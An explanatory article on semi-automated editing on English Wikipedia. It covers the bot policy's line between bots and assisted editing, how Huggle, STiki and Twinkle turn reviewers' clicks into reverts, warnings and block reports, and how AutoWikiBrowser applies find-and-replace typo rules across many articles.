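# Semi-automated editing on Wikipedia: the tools, the rule on bot-like editing, and responsibility for approved edits

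## What semi-automated editing is, and how it differs from running a bot

In semi-automated editing, also called assisted editing, software finds or drafts a change and a person decides whether to save it. Wikipedia's volunteers use it for repetitive upkeep such as fixing typos, undoing vandalism, sorting very short articles by subject and repairing links to disambiguation pages, which list several subjects with the same name. The best-known tools on the English Wikipedia are Huggle, Twinkle and AutoWikiBrowser. A bot is a program that edits without a person deciding on each edit. A volunteer using one of the faster semi-automated tools can work at close to a bot's speed.

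On English Wikipedia, a bot's operator, the person who runs it and is responsible for it, must get approval for each task in advance and normally gives the bot its own account. Someone using a semi-automated tool ordinarily needs no bot approval, and the edits appear under that person's own account.

### The vocabulary of a wiki

Wikipedia runs on software called MediaWiki, which stores each page as source text, or wikitext, and turns it into the page that readers see. An edit is a saved change to that text. MediaWiki keeps earlier versions in the page's history, so a reader can view a diff, which shows the text before and after an edit, and an editor can revert an edit by making a new one that undoes it. New edits appear in a public feed called recent changes and on the watchlists of editors who follow those pages.

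An editor's abilities depend partly on user rights, the permissions that go with an account. Only trusted users have the rollback right, which lets them revert edits with one click. Administrators can block accounts and delete pages. Bureaucrats, a much smaller group, can give an account administrator or bot status.

A user script is code, usually JavaScript, that an editor loads to change how the MediaWiki interface looks or behaves. Some scripts only change colours. Twinkle is far more elaborate, and it is also a gadget, which means an editor can switch it on from the preferences menu without editing any code.

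Editors decide what should happen to pages by consensus, which they reach through open discussion rather than by counting votes. A small change that nobody would mind on one page can irritate many people when it appears on ten thousand, so a bot's operator has to show consensus for the task before starting. The operator posts a public request describing what the program will do, and other editors comment on it. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, made up of volunteers with experience of writing and running bots, typically authorises a short supervised trial. If there is consensus for the task and the program works correctly, the group approves it and a bureaucrat gives the account a bot flag, which hides its edits from the default view of recent changes.

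### Bots, assisted editing and scripts

Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in May 2024, covers fully automated programs, higher-speed tools and software that helps people with their own editing. It defines bots as programs that make changes automatically and are assumed to need no further human decisions once they are running. Assisted or semi-automated editing uses lower-speed tools and scripts that can help users decide what to do but leave the decision to them. The policy separately defines scripts as personalised code that either automates a process or just improves the interface.

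These terms overlap because "script" describes a piece of software, while "bot" and "assisted editing" describe how much a person does while the software runs. A script may only tidy a menu, or it may help its user make a long series of assisted edits. Most scripts are harmless, and people do not normally need approval to use them.

The policy's definition of assisted editing includes the word "lower-speed", so it depends on pace as well as human decision, and a very fast tool does not clearly qualify even if a person controls it. The guidelines on assisted editing further down the same policy set a looser test, under which the tools must not alter content without "some human interaction". Read generously, that test could be met by much less than a considered judgment on every change.

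In the usual case, according to Wikipedia's *Bots/Dictionary*, an explanatory page without the force of policy, the tool presents each edit to a person, who must approve it individually before it goes through. The dictionary also classes work with Twinkle as assisted editing, although Twinkle mostly supplies ready-made forms for standard notices and nominations. Wikipedians ordinarily use the term in this broad sense.

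### Why bots face stricter treatment

The policy gives three reasons for requiring bots to meet high standards before they run: they can edit far faster than humans, each of their edits gets less scrutiny than a human editor would give, and they may cause severe disruption if they malfunction or are misused. These risks compound, since a fast bot with a bad rule can spoil many pages before anyone looks at the first.

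Semi-automated editing has some of a bot's speed, so the case for treating it more leniently rests mostly on human review. A person sees each change and can reject it, so they should catch a faulty rule on the first page where it goes wrong. This argument holds only while the person is actually checking the changes, and a click doesn't prove that they are. The policy makes some allowance for this, because a process with less human involvement is more likely to count as a bot.

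Some edits also need a person's judgment, however slowly they are made. One example in the bot dictionary is "Dr. Suess", which is nearly always a misspelling of Dr. Seuss, the children's author. But there was a real Dr. Hans Eduard Suess, and a program that corrected every instance would misspell his name. Wikipedians call such changes context-sensitive.

Under the bot policy, unsupervised bots should not make changes of this sort, because nobody can realistically account for every false positive (here, correct text that the program would alter). The restriction covers correcting spelling, grammar and punctuation, converting text from one regional variety of English to another, and adding templates that mark wording as vague or evasive. A bot may be exempt if its operator can demonstrate that no false positives will arise, for instance by working once through a complete list of changes drawn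 up beforehand. The community may also agree to let a task run unsupervised and accept some rate of error, as it has for fully automatic bots that revert vandalism.

Spelling correction is probably the clearest case for semi-automated editing. A program can quickly find every "Suess" in the encyclopedia, which nobody could do by hand, but it can't reliably tell whether each one is a misspelling of "Seuss" or a different surname spelled correctly. A person can usually tell from the sentence.

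### Placing a tool by four steps

Every edit involves picking a page, drafting a change, deciding whether to make it, and saving it. Any tool can be classified by which of these four steps a person performs and which the software performs.

| | Picks the page | Drafts the change | Decides | Saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual editing | Editor | Editor | Editor | Editor |
| Twinkle | Editor | Script fills in standard text for the action the editor chose | Editor | Script, from the editor's account |
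| Huggle | Program, from a queue of recent edits | Program prepares the revert and a warning | Editor | Program, from the editor's account |
| AutoWikiBrowser | Program, from a list the editor built | Program, by rules the editor set | Editor, page by page | Program, from the editor's account |
| Full bot | Program, within its approved task | Program | Nobody, for the single edit | Program, from the bot's account |

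Only the "Decides" column cleanly separates the bot from everything above it. Software saves the edit in every row except the first, so saving doesn't set the bot apart. Drafting doesn't reliably do so either, because AutoWikiBrowser and a bot may apply the same find-and-replace rule to the same page.

The assisted tools in the table also differ in how users come to the pages they edit. A Twinkle user has normally noticed a problem and decided what to do about it before using the script, whereas Huggle and AutoWikiBrowser present pages for the user to review. Both count as semi-automated editing, but reviewing a stream of pages is a different mental task from acting on a problem one has noticed, and attention seems more likely to slip during review.

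The same program can be used for semi-automated editing or to run a bot. AutoWikiBrowser is one of the most popular assisted-editing tools and, according to the bot dictionary, also the basis of many fully automated bots. Which category it falls into depends on whether a person still approves each page.

Some arrangements, such as the "manual bot", don't fit any row exactly. The dictionary describes a manual bot as a person making repetitive edits from a dedicated bot account, often with a semi-automated tool. The account needs approval like any other bot's. This arrangement lets someone apply human judgment to context-sensitive edits in bulk, while the bot flag keeps those edits from flooding recent changes. The dictionary also calls a manual bot a "semi-automated bot", which is a much narrower term than semi-automated editing.

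In another mixed case, a bot makes a particular change at a user's request, so a person has decided on the edit but may never open the page. Under the policy, the bot should preferably edit from the user's own account through OAuth, a system that lets a program act for a user without knowing the password. OAbot, for example, edits as the users who grant it access. If the edit comes from the bot's account instead, the operator must publicly disclose which user directed it and verify that user's identity by a method that is hard to fake. The user must know enough to keep the edit within consensus.

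### What an operator takes on

A remark by the Wikipedia editor Headbomb, reproduced in the bot policy, compares approval to a driving licence. Driving without one can get a person into trouble even if they drive well, and having one doesn't allow them to run people over. Any administrator may summarily block an account that performs automated tasks without approval. An approved bot may still edit only while logged in to its own account, whose name should make the automation obvious. By accepted norm, it makes no more than twenty edits a minute without explicit approval. Except on the most urgent tasks, it should run slowly enough for people to review its edits when they need to. A completely new task usually requires a new request for approval.

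Very little of this applies to assisted editing. Anyone who plans a large number of assisted edits should first confirm that there is clear consensus for them, and may want to point to that consensus in the edit summaries, the short notes that accompany each edit. Editors may use a separate account for the work, but they may use a bot account only if the task has been approved. A tool's developers may also require permission to use it, as AutoWikiBrowser's did, but that permission does not replace bot approval for tasks that need it.

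No numerical threshold separates assisted editing from running a bot, so even a careful editor runs some risk of being treated as a bot operator. Others are more likely to treat a process as a bot if it is faster, makes more edits or involves less human input. An editor in doubt should file an approval request, and the Bot Approvals Group then decides whether the full approval process and a separate account are necessary. A separate rule on bot-like editing covers human editors whose fast or large-scale edits cause trouble, whatever software they used.

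Anyone who wants to create articles or other reader-facing pages on a large scale needs bot approval, whether a program does it alone or a person takes part. Editors never agreed on a definition of "large-scale", though nobody opposed a suggestion that it mean anything above 25 or 50 pages.

### The semi-bot, and Meta-Wiki's broader definition

Semi-automated editing developed as a middle category alongside the tools. VandalProof, an early program for finding and undoing vandalism, sped up the work while a person judged the edits. In 2006 editors proposed a guideline that would have made such programs a separate class, called "semi-bots". The bot policy of May 2024 has no such class. It covers semi-automated editing in a few paragraphs of guidelines and leaves ambiguous cases to the Bot Approvals Group.

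There is some merit in basing the rules on speed, volume and human involvement. Rules for a class of programs would be hard to apply to AutoWikiBrowser, which could fall inside or outside the class depending on how its user had set it up. Rules about the editing itself avoid this problem, but they leave the uncertainty already described.

Meta-Wiki, the site where volunteers coordinate work across Wikipedia's language editions and its sister projects, defines bots more broadly than English Wikipedia does, including semi-automated processes that run with reduced human supervision. That definition could reasonably cover a session in which an editor uses AutoWikiBrowser to work through a list of a thousand pages, glancing at each diff before clicking. On English Wikipedia, the same session is assisted editing by default, because a person has approved every page. It requires bot permission only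 if the edits are too fast, too numerous or too lightly checked.

The two definitions would give the same result for most sessions. They would differ when a person formally decides on each edit but barely supervises the process. Anyone else would find this hard to observe, since a glance and a careful reading can produce identical edits. Local policy governs on English Wikipedia, so even a bot with global approval, which lets it work across many wikis, has to meet the local requirements.

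## How Huggle, STiki and Twinkle turn a reviewer's click into reverts and warnings

Vandalism, in Wikipedia's sense, is editing that deliberately damages a page. An editor can look for it by hand by opening recent changes and checking the diffs one by one, but new edits usually arrive too quickly for this to work, according to the May 2024 version of Wikipedia's list of patrol software, *Cleaning up vandalism/Tools*. Huggle and STiki deal with the volume by choosing which edits a reviewer sees and in what order. Twinkle leaves the choice of page to the user and speeds up the steps that follow.

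A click in these tools can undo an edit, and it may also put a warning on the author's record or give the software another training example. Either of these additional effects can change how the software ranks later edits.

### One cycle of Huggle

Reviewers run Huggle on their own computers. A volunteer known as Gurch wrote the original, and other volunteers later took over the project, which had moved to the programming language C++ by 2022. Huggle receives a stream of new edits from what its developers call a provider. According to Wikipedia's *Huggle* page, this can be anything that distributes information about edits, such as the recent changes feed on the chat network IRC. Huggle analyses each edit before the reviewer sees it. It also shares information with other tools, including ClueBot NG, a bot that uses machine learning to find and revert vandalism.

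The analysis determines an edit's place in a queue. *Working Within Wikipedia* (Geiger, 2009), the slides for a talk on how Wikipedians enforce their standards, lists the ranking factors used at the time. The program looked for obscenities, capital letters, gibberish, poor spelling and grammar, and very large additions or removals of text or links. It also looked for people whom other editors had already reverted, warned or blocked.

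In *The Work of Sustaining Order in Wikipedia* (2010), R. Stuart Geiger and David Ribes describe Huggle's default queue. Vaseva copied out the passages in *Add notes on "Banning of a vandal"* for research on Wikipedia's edit filters. Edits that removed a lot of content moved up the queue, and those that replaced a whole page with blank text also got a red "X". Huggle treated unregistered authors as more suspicious than registered ones. Earlier reverts by users of assisted tools also counted against an author, and edits by authors who already had warnings went to the top.

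Huggle also keeps a shared list of trusted users and a "badness" score for other users. The scores are stored on each reviewer's own computer, so the same edit may appear at different places in two reviewers' queues. But warnings are public, so every copy of the program can read them.

The default queue left out edits by bots and by other Huggle users. This spared reviewers from checking edits that were probably repairs. But if a Huggle user reverted a good edit, the mistake wouldn't appear in another reviewer's default queue. Someone else had to notice it, perhaps the author of the reverted edit or an editor with the page on their watchlist.

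Once Huggle has ordered the queue, it shows the diff for the edit at the front, so the reviewer doesn't have to decide which edit to look at next. The diff can reveal damage that a reader of the article would miss. If somebody removes an entire section, the remaining text may still read well, as Geiger and Ribes point out, but the diff shows a large block of missing text.

A diff is less helpful for judging why someone removed text. A reader who deletes a false paragraph about a living person without explanation can produce much the same diff as a vandal who deletes a true one. The reviewer may need to open the article or check its sources to tell them apart. Huggle is fast partly because reviewers can skip that step in easy cases.

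If the edit looks bad, one click reverts it and brings up the next edit. Huggle can, as part of the same action, post a warning on the author's talk page, where other editors leave messages. The reviewer may therefore only read a diff and press a button, while the software edits both the article and the talk page.

Reviewers can change some of this, for example by setting up their queues so that unregistered authors don't count as more suspicious. Geiger and Ribes thought such departures from the usual routine were always possible but took extra effort and some technical skill. The default order therefore determines which edits most reviewers spend their time on.

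### How warnings build up to a report

Huggle writes its warnings from templates, which are prewritten standard messages. The warnings have four levels, and the fourth is a final warning. Each template includes a code for its level, so another program can read the author's talk page and work out which warning should come next. If Huggle finds a level-one warning there, it can issue a level-two warning after the next bad edit. The reviewer who catches that edit doesn't need to know the first reviewer or search through the author's earlier contributions.

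If an editor vandalizes again after a fourth warning, the tools can report them to a noticeboard called Administrator intervention against vandalism, or AIV. Geiger's slides describe reports that include diffs of the earlier vandalism for an administrator to check. Bots remove reports once an administrator has dealt with them or they have expired, and post a notice when too many are waiting. Administrators made between 500 and 1,000 blocks a day in 2009, by Geiger's count.

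If reviewers issue one warning for each bad edit and don't skip any levels, a vandal receives four warnings and is reported after a fifth bad edit. The total may be much higher if some edits go unnoticed for a while. In serious cases, reviewers can shorten the sequence by issuing an "only warning", which some newer patrol tools also offer.

The rules for these steps are looser than the software makes them look. Wikipedia's *Recent changes patrol*, a guide for people who check new edits, says warning an author is optional, though it also tells patrollers to make a regular habit of it. It cites separate guidance that a final warning should always come before a report. According to Geiger and Ribes, administrators generally won't temporarily block someone who has had fewer than four warnings, but this is their usual practice, and they don't have to block someone who has had four.

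The guide says warnings can teach new editors how Wikipedia works, reduce conflict, and alert administrators to repeat offenders. Geiger and Ribes found that, in the case they studied, warnings had come to serve mainly the last purpose, and reviewers used the vandal's talk page more as a shared database than as a place to talk to the vandal.

This system depends heavily on the first few warnings being right. A mistaken warning moves the user's next edit up the queue and makes it look worse to its reviewer. If that reviewer also makes a mistake, the software issues a higher-level warning. Four warnings are therefore weaker evidence than four independent judgments. Administrators can guard against this by opening the diffs in the report rather than relying on the number of warnings.

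### STiki's ranking without the text

STiki, introduced by West, Kannan and Lee (2010), also shows suspicious edits to a reviewer. It originally ranked them by their metadata (the time, article, editor and edit summary) rather than their wording. The name comes from "spatio-temporal", West and colleagues' term for patterns across time and across groups of articles or editors.

The system had ten inputs. Six were fairly simple:

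- the time of day
- the day of the week
- the time since the editor registered or first edited
- the time since anyone last edited the article
- the time since the editor last vandalised a page
- the length of the edit summary

The other four were reputations, which STiki calculated for the article, its categories, the editor, and the editor's geographical area. These were based on past vandalism, with older incidents counting for less. The category and area reputations provided evidence when the article or editor had little or no history. But a well-meaning editor could get a higher vandalism score because other people in the same area had vandalized articles.

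A central server monitored an IRC channel for new edits, fetched their metadata, and calculated the ten inputs. It then calculated a vandalism score using support vector regression, a machine-learning method that predicts a number from past examples. The STiki program, which ran on reviewers' own computers, showed them the likely vandalism as diffs. If a reviewer classified an edit as vandalism, the program reverted it.

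The server learned partly from these classifications of edits as good or bad. It also automatically identified older edits that administrators had undone with rollback, and learned from those. Both kinds of example record which edits people chose to revert, and those were not always vandalism. If reviewers consistently misjudge some kind of edit, a system trained on their decisions may show them more of those edits.

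West and colleagues argued that metadata had advantages over text, and their earlier work had found that it performed about as well as language-based methods while being more efficient, harder to evade, and usable in any language. It is plausible that metadata is harder to evade, since a vandal can easily avoid swearing but can't instantly acquire a long record of good edits. The comparison came from the tool's own designers, though. STiki also left the person reading the diff to judge whether a particular sentence was true or abusive, which metadata alone can't show.

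### Twinkle starts from a page the user has chosen

Twinkle, which has no queue, runs in the web browser and adds links for common actions to the page the user is viewing.

Reverting is one of those actions. The 2022 version of Wikipedia's page on Twinkle lists three types of rollback function, along with warnings, welcome messages and semi-automatic reports of vandals. With one click, a reviewer can use Twinkle to undo several edits by the same person. The reviewer doesn't need the rollback right, because any editor may restore an older version of a page and the script only automates the steps.

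Twinkle can also be used for tasks that have little to do with vandalism. Users can add maintenance tags, which are notices that an article has a problem such as missing sources. They can nominate a page for deletion or request speedy deletion, a procedure that lets an administrator delete a page without a full discussion if it meets one of a fixed set of criteria. Administrators get further options, including blocking accounts.

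This makes Twinkle slower than Huggle for clearing obvious vandalism, but more useful when the user has to decide what kind of problem a page has. A new article might need a tag, a deletion discussion, or no action. Easy access to every option doesn't help the user choose the right one, and a mistaken deletion request can discourage an author more than a single revert.

A reviewer can also work down recent changes with Twinkle, using it much as others use Huggle. RedWarn, a later browser tool, narrowed the difference between the two. It could revert all of a user's recent edits to a page in one click, and its "quick rollback" options filled in an edit summary and selected a warning template, according to Wikipedia's *RedWarn* page as of June 2025.

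### How several reviewers got one vandal blocked

Geiger and Ribes based their 2010 paper on one series of bad edits by an unregistered user. They used a method they called trace ethnography, which means reconstructing what people did from the records their software leaves. On Wikipedia these include page histories, warning messages and noticeboard reports. The vandal was temporarily blocked, although the paper's title uses the word "banning".

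The user made about twenty bad edits in an hour, and four people responded, according to a student's post summarizing the paper under the same title, *The Work of Sustaining Order in Wikipedia* (Lisle, 2020). A reader commenting on the post noted that the process took only fifteen minutes. Each of the four dealt with the edits they came across, without planning the response together, and their tools passed the results on.

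After the first warning, the user removed a large amount of text from an article. Huggle put this edit in many reviewers' queues because it gave priority to mass removals by unregistered users who already had warnings. A green "1" beside the article's name showed that the user had received a level-one warning.

The user kept vandalizing pages and receiving warnings. When one reviewer reported the user to Administrator intervention against vandalism (AIV), Huggle attached three edits that earlier warnings had identified as vandalism. The reviewer did not have to search for these edits, some of which other people had flagged.

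That reviewer later encountered another bad edit by the same user, who by then had four warnings and an open report. Because the reviewer was not an administrator, Huggle could not offer the option to block the user, so it added the new incident to the open report. For an administrator who was also using Huggle, the program detected the report and displayed a prompt to block the user temporarily. After the block, a bot named HBC AIV helperbot7 removed the obsolete report from the noticeboard.

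Geiger and Ribes regard this as distributed cognition, meaning thinking that takes place across several people and the equipment they use. They compare it to navigation on a large ship, where the navigator knows the ship's course only through the work of dozens of crew members. On Wikipedia, reviewers judged individual diffs, and the warning templates reduced those judgments to a number. That number determined what Huggle showed the next reviewer and which actions it offered.

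Geiger and Ribes argued that these tools had changed the task of reviewing, contrary to the common view that they were force multipliers that only let people do the same work faster. A reviewer could now help to block someone without knowing much about the article's subject or the user's history. Earlier researchers had tended to overlook the software because bots had once made only 2–4% of edits, but Geiger and Ribes put the figure at 16.33% by the time they wrote.

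This is quite different from academic review, where an editor normally looks for someone who knows the field. Geiger and Ribes thought that the expertise of Wikipedia's reviewers lay in using the tools and in the common-sense judgments the tools made possible. This expertise is enough to recognise a page full of obscenities, but it is much less reliable for an edit that changes a date or a chemical formula, because such an error can look reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the subject.

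They also saw a moral side to the arrangement, since reverting and blocking determine whose contributions stay in the encyclopedia. They didn't conclude that software had removed reviewers' freedom to choose. A reviewer could always inspect an author's other edits, write a personal message or ignore Huggle's suggestion. But the tools made some of these actions easy and others slow, and reviewers in a hurry will mostly choose the easy ones.

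The case is good evidence that knowledge of the vandal was spread across people and software. No reviewer had to discover the whole pattern alone, and the block depended on records that several of them had made. It is weaker evidence that the network made the decision, because an administrator still had to agree to the block and could have refused after looking at the diffs. A single case can't show how often administrators look closely before agreeing, or how accurate reviewers are. Later studies examined reviewers' accuracy directly.

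### Who may use the patrol tools

On English Wikipedia, anyone may download Huggle, but only people with the rollback right can use its full features. According to the tools list, this is because of the program's "fast-paced nature". Some other wikis don't require the right, so the requirement is the local community's choice rather than a technical necessity.

Administrators can take the rollback right away from an editor who persistently fails to explain their reverts, whatever tool or method they use. Under the June 2024 version of Wikipedia's rollback page, administrators should first warn the editor and allow time for a response. Because full access to Huggle requires rollback, removing the right also lets administrators stop a careless reviewer from working at high speed without blocking them from ordinary editing.

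Rollback on its own leaves only a generic edit summary, and Wikipedia limits when people may use it that way. According to the 2022 version of Wikipedia's rollback page, those limits don't apply if the user or a tool adds an appropriate explanation, and the revert is then subject to the same standards as any other. A patrol tool can therefore make rollback acceptable in more situations, as well as faster, provided the explanation fits the edit.

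Other tools that present a rapid series of edits have similar requirements. SWViewer, a web application that can monitor several wikis at once, requires rollback rights. AntiVandal, a web tool similar to Huggle, requires rollback rights or administrator status.

| Tool | How the user comes to an edit | Who may use it on English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Huggle | Ranked queue | Users with rollback, for full features |
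| SWViewer | Real-time feed of recent changes | Users with rollback |
| AntiVandal | Real-time monitoring, with an interface like Huggle's | Users with rollback, and administrators |
| RC Patrol | Recent changes, with machine-learning scores | Users with rollback, and administrators |
| Twinkle | The user finds the page | Autoconfirmed users |

Twinkle is open to autoconfirmed accounts, which have passed a low threshold for age and number of edits. Many more people can therefore use it than Huggle, even though both tools can revert, warn and report. The access rules seem to treat speed as the main source of risk. In 2010, STiki's designers were trying to attract many users, partly because each reviewer's classifications helped to train the system.

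### The tools and scoring models in recent use

A July 2025 version of Wikipedia's list of patrol tools (*CUV/T*) still includes Huggle and Twinkle. It also recommends SWViewer, AntiVandal, RC Patrol, RedWarn, and Ultraviolet, a browser tool with functions like RedWarn's. STiki is missing from both this version and the May 2024 one. The list doesn't name a direct replacement, but reviewers who want software to pick out suspicious edits now have several alternatives.

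Inclusion in the list shows that editors still direct people to a tool, which is weak evidence that someone maintains it. The list doesn't give release dates or name active maintainers, so it doesn't show which of these programs were still regularly maintained in 2026. Some entries may also be out of date. For example, RC Patrol's description still refers to the scoring service ORES, which the section on scoring services has replaced with another system, LiftWing.

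ORES offered machine-learning predictions that any patrol tool could request. Its "damaging" model estimated whether an edit harmed an article, and its "good-faith" model estimated whether the author meant well. Separate estimates are useful because a new editor may break a table while trying to correct it. If a damaging edit was probably well meant, a reviewer can fix the problem and explain it instead of starting with a vandalism warning.

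The list describes LiftWing as a service with models for the same two questions and for article quality. The move from ORES therefore seems to have changed the system that delivers the scores more than what they measure. A newer model estimates the risk that someone will revert an edit. According to *New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters*, a help page for MediaWiki's own recent changes filters, it supports every language edition of Wikipedia and needs no manual training by volunteers. The older damaging and good-faith models needed volunteers at each wiki to score sample edits first.

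Huggle could use ORES scores alongside its own rules, but only if a wiki turned them on. A developer explained on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where programmers track bugs and requests, that basic support let Huggle fetch and display a score. Adding a few lines to the wiki's Huggle settings would make Huggle use the scores in evaluating edits. The sample settings included the ORES service's web address and an "amplifier" of 220 for its scores. If the scoring service changed, someone would presumably have to update the address.

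Reviewers did not necessarily find the scores easy to use. *Proposed Huggle improvements*, a design document from when the program used ORES, criticized Huggle for making people hover over an edit in the queue to see its numerical score and for not explaining the scale. The document proposed ready-made filters such as "Likely vandalism" and "Problem edits by good-faith newcomers", which would have let reviewers choose the kind of problem to work on.

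## How AutoWikiBrowser makes repetitive changes across many articles

AutoWikiBrowser, or AWB, is a free Windows desktop program for making the same kind of change, such as correcting a misspelling or adding a category, on dozens or hundreds of pages. Its users start with a change they want to make, whereas Huggle users respond to edits that other people have just made. A volunteer known as Bluemoose, who has since retired, wrote the original program, and other volunteers still maintain it. People on Wikipedia's AutoWikiBrowser discussion page were using version 6.4.0.0 in June 2025.

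According to Wikipedia's AutoWikiBrowser (AWB) page as of April 2024, every run follows the same steps. The user makes a list of pages, sets the changes and an edit summary, and clicks "Start". AWB loads the first page, applies the changes and displays the diff. The user can edit the text before clicking "Save" or "Skip", and AWB then loads the next page. If a rule is faulty, the same mistake will appear in the proposed edits to page after page, so much of the work of avoiding errors comes before the first diff appears.

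### Building the page list

AWB can make its list from a category, the links on a page, the pages that link to it, search results, the user's watchlist or a plain text file. To search the whole encyclopedia, a user can download a database dump, a copy of Wikipedia's text, and scan it on their own computer. In April 2024, the dump took up about 79 GB once unpacked. Scanning it puts no load on Wikipedia's servers and allows searches that would be too slow on the site itself.

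John of Reading, a volunteer who has corrected spelling in bulk since 2010, describes his method in *Typo fixing with AutoWikiBrowser*. He downloads a dump every couple of months and searches it for many misspellings at once. If the list is going to be long, he runs the first one or two percent of the scan, then adjusts the search to remove some of the false positives. He also leaves out certain pages. Most are old discussions, some are articles where odd spellings belong, such as "Commonly misspelled English words", and a few are articles where he has made a mistake before or wants to stay out of a slow edit war.

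### Find-and-replace rules

The simplest rule replaces one exact piece of text with another. AWB also accepts regular expressions, which are patterns that describe many possible pieces of text. To look for misspellings of "Louisiana", John of Reading searched for this one:

`\blou[ains]+a\b`

Each `\b` marks the edge of a word. The text between them must be "lou", then one or more letters from the set a, i, n and s in any order, then a final "a". If the search ignores capitals, it matches "Lousiana" and "Louisana", among others. He found 26 different misspellings this way and made 210 fixes.

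The pattern also matches the correct spelling and the name Louisa. His search turned up 33 cases of "Lousia", a misspelling of "Louisa". A rule that replaced every match with "Louisiana" would have wrongly changed all of those names, along with every correctly spelled "Louisa". A broad pattern is useful for finding pages, but the rule that changes the text usually has to be narrower.

To make the changes, he starts with more than 4,000 spelling rules he has accumulated. Below them he adds a rule that replaces anything the original search would still match with the word "INVESTIGATE", so that an error he has no correction for stands out in the diff. He might save that word into an article by mistake, so he searches Wikipedia for it every day or two.

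### General fixes and shared typo rules

AWB can propose other changes alongside the user's own, including a set called general fixes that is on by default. According to *AutoWikiBrowser/General fixes*, a chapter of the program's user manual, these fixes should be uncontroversial and need little human oversight, and many are cosmetic. For example, the program can repair a web address that begins with "http://" twice, merge duplicate references, put categories in their usual place, or correct the commas in a date.

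A few of the fixes add claims about the article's subject. If a biography has a category for the person's year of birth but none for their death, AWB can add the category "Living people". It doesn't do this if the person is dead or thought to be dead, or was born more than 115 years ago. These checks will catch many errors, but an article may not mention that its subject has died. A reviewer then has to spot a false statement about a person among several harmless changes to spacing and punctuation, which is a good reason not to rely on the manual's statement that the fixes need little oversight.

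Formatting fixes can also go out of date. In June 2025 an editor asked on the discussion page why AWB was still adding a second blank line before stub templates, the notices that mark very short articles. Wikipedia's style guidance no longer called for the extra line. A maintainer replied that the latest release had corrected this but was an optional update. He suggested asking people with older versions to update or to take care with the spacing. John of Reading had general fixes turned off at the time because another discussion about them was unresolved.

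The second set is a shared list of spelling and grammar rules called RegExTypoFix, which volunteers have developed in public since 2006. Each rule offers only one replacement. *AutoWikiBrowser/Typos*, the list's page, tells contributors to test each rule before adding it and to leave it out if it sometimes damages correct text. For example, one rule corrects misspellings of "during", but the version for capitalised words leaves "Durig" alone because it is a surname.

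AWB loads these rules from the wiki page when a user turns the feature on, so both improvements and errors in the rules can reach other users without a new release of the program. According to the page, accuracy should reach 100% on everyday English, but the list is not accurate enough to use on an encyclopedia unless a person checks every proposed correction. These claims can both be true because an encyclopedia contains many surnames, foreign words and old texts.

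AWB reduces the risk by not applying these typo rules to quotations, italics, image names, link targets or any text that follows a colon or an asterisk. If a rule matches a link target, AWB ignores that rule for the whole page. This probably prevents many mistakes with names, since an unusual spelling in a link is often a name.

This protection also leaves real errors in place. Chris_the_speller (2012), an editor who worked on the typo list, asked for a way to apply the rules to the protected text. Users could already write a find-and-replace rule to fix one or two misspellings there, but not the more than 3,000 in the shared list. He thought quite a few users were ready to take off "the training wheels". Some surely were, but the setting would also have been available to less careful users, and a word inside a quotation looks much like any other word in a diff.

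### Skipping pages and reading the diff

Many pages on a list need no change, perhaps because someone has already fixed the error. Skip conditions let AWB pass over them. In July 2020, a contributor to Wikipedia's AutoWikiBrowser talk page explained the most basic one, using a rule that replaces "sppeling" with "spelling" as an example. If the page doesn't contain "sppeling" and the user has ticked the box for skipping unchanged pages, AWB moves on automatically. If the box is unticked, AWB displays a "No changes" message and waits for the user to click "Skip".

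Users can also skip pages that contain or lack a particular phrase. They can mark some rules as minor and skip any page where only minor rules apply, which is useful for changes that are correct but not worth an edit by themselves.

The length of a list is therefore a poor guide to how many edits a person made. In June 2025 the user StefenTower reported on the discussion page that he had tested a new build of AWB by running typo fixing on more than 20,000 articles. Most no longer contained typos that AWB could catch, so he presumably had to look at only a fraction of them.

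When AWB does stop at a page, the user can do more than save or skip the edit. John of Reading, for example, opens the page history if the text looks like vandalism. If he can't understand a sentence, he doesn't correct it. If a rule has damaged correct text, he considers rewriting the rule to prevent the same error on later pages. If the rule has found a real error but made the wrong correction, he can type the right one. If the change falls inside a quotation or a book title, he tries to check the source in another window. He typically saves edits to around 40% of the articles on his lists.

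### When the spelling is wrong but the correction is too

AWB's typo rules avoid quotations, but a user's own find-and-replace rules may cover the whole page, as John of Reading's do. Such a rule might correct a misspelled word in a quoted letter. This restores the original wording if a Wikipedia editor made the mistake while copying the letter, but misquotes the letter if its writer made the mistake. The diff looks the same in both cases, so the user can tell them apart only by checking the source.

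Wikipedia's style guidance recommends fixing insignificant errors in quoted text, so a correction may be acceptable even if the mistake was in the original. John of Reading uses different edit summaries to record whether he checked the source, applied the style guidance or assumed a copying error. He admits that a plain summary for a change inside a quotation may mean he didn't notice the quotation, and invites people to revert the change if necessary. He doesn't record how often this happens, but it shows that even an editor who has thought carefully about the problem can miss a quotation.

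Names and foreign words cause a much larger number of false positives. "Micheal" may be a misspelling of Michael, but it is also a common name in Ireland, so he corrected it only where he could verify the person's name. "Exercice" is a misspelling in English and a perfectly good word in French. His notes give counts for some of the worst cases:

| Proposed correction | Year | Fixes | False positives |
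|---|---|---|---|
| "cant" to "can't" | 2014 | 60 | 2,000 |
| "chanel" to "channel" | 2014 | 60 | 3,000 |
| "heros" to "heroes" | 2017 | More than 50 | 800 |
| "staring" to "starring" | 2020 | 15 | 4,000 |
| "sargent" to "sergeant" | 2020 | 35 | 10,000 |

These figures are rounded, and he tended to write them down for words that gave him trouble, so they don't represent spelling rules in general. They count the matches he had to reject or filter out, not mistaken edits he saved. His search for "locus" as a misspelling of "locust" found about 6,000 uses and only one error, which should have been "lotus".

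A more elaborate pattern can exclude many false positives before anyone sees them, but it takes work to build. By 2020 the pattern for "sargent" was 6,700 characters long, and in 2024 he skipped the word. For "loose" as a mistake for "lose", he used a 19-kilobyte pattern in 2017 and corrected 180 cases out of 69,000. In 2021 he used a simple search for likely errors instead and made 19 corrections. The simple search must have missed some real mistakes, but it spared him most of the checking.

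He wrote in 2023 that other editors now keep up with the easy misspellings, which leaves him with lists where most matches are correct and a program can't easily pick out the errors. If that is true more widely, the remaining spelling work depends more on human judgment than it did when he began.

### Speed and missed errors

Small error rates add up quickly. Suppose an editor goes through eight pages a minute for three hours and saves nearly all of them. That is about 1,440 edits at 7.5 seconds each, including page loading. If 2% of AWB's proposed changes are wrong, the editor will see about 29 wrong changes. An editor who catches 90% of them will save about three, and one who catches half will save about 14.

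The second reviewer's work would still look good. About 99% of the saved edits would be right, and someone who checked 50 at random would have roughly a 60% chance of finding no mistakes. The remaining errors might stay in the articles until a reader who knew the subject noticed them.

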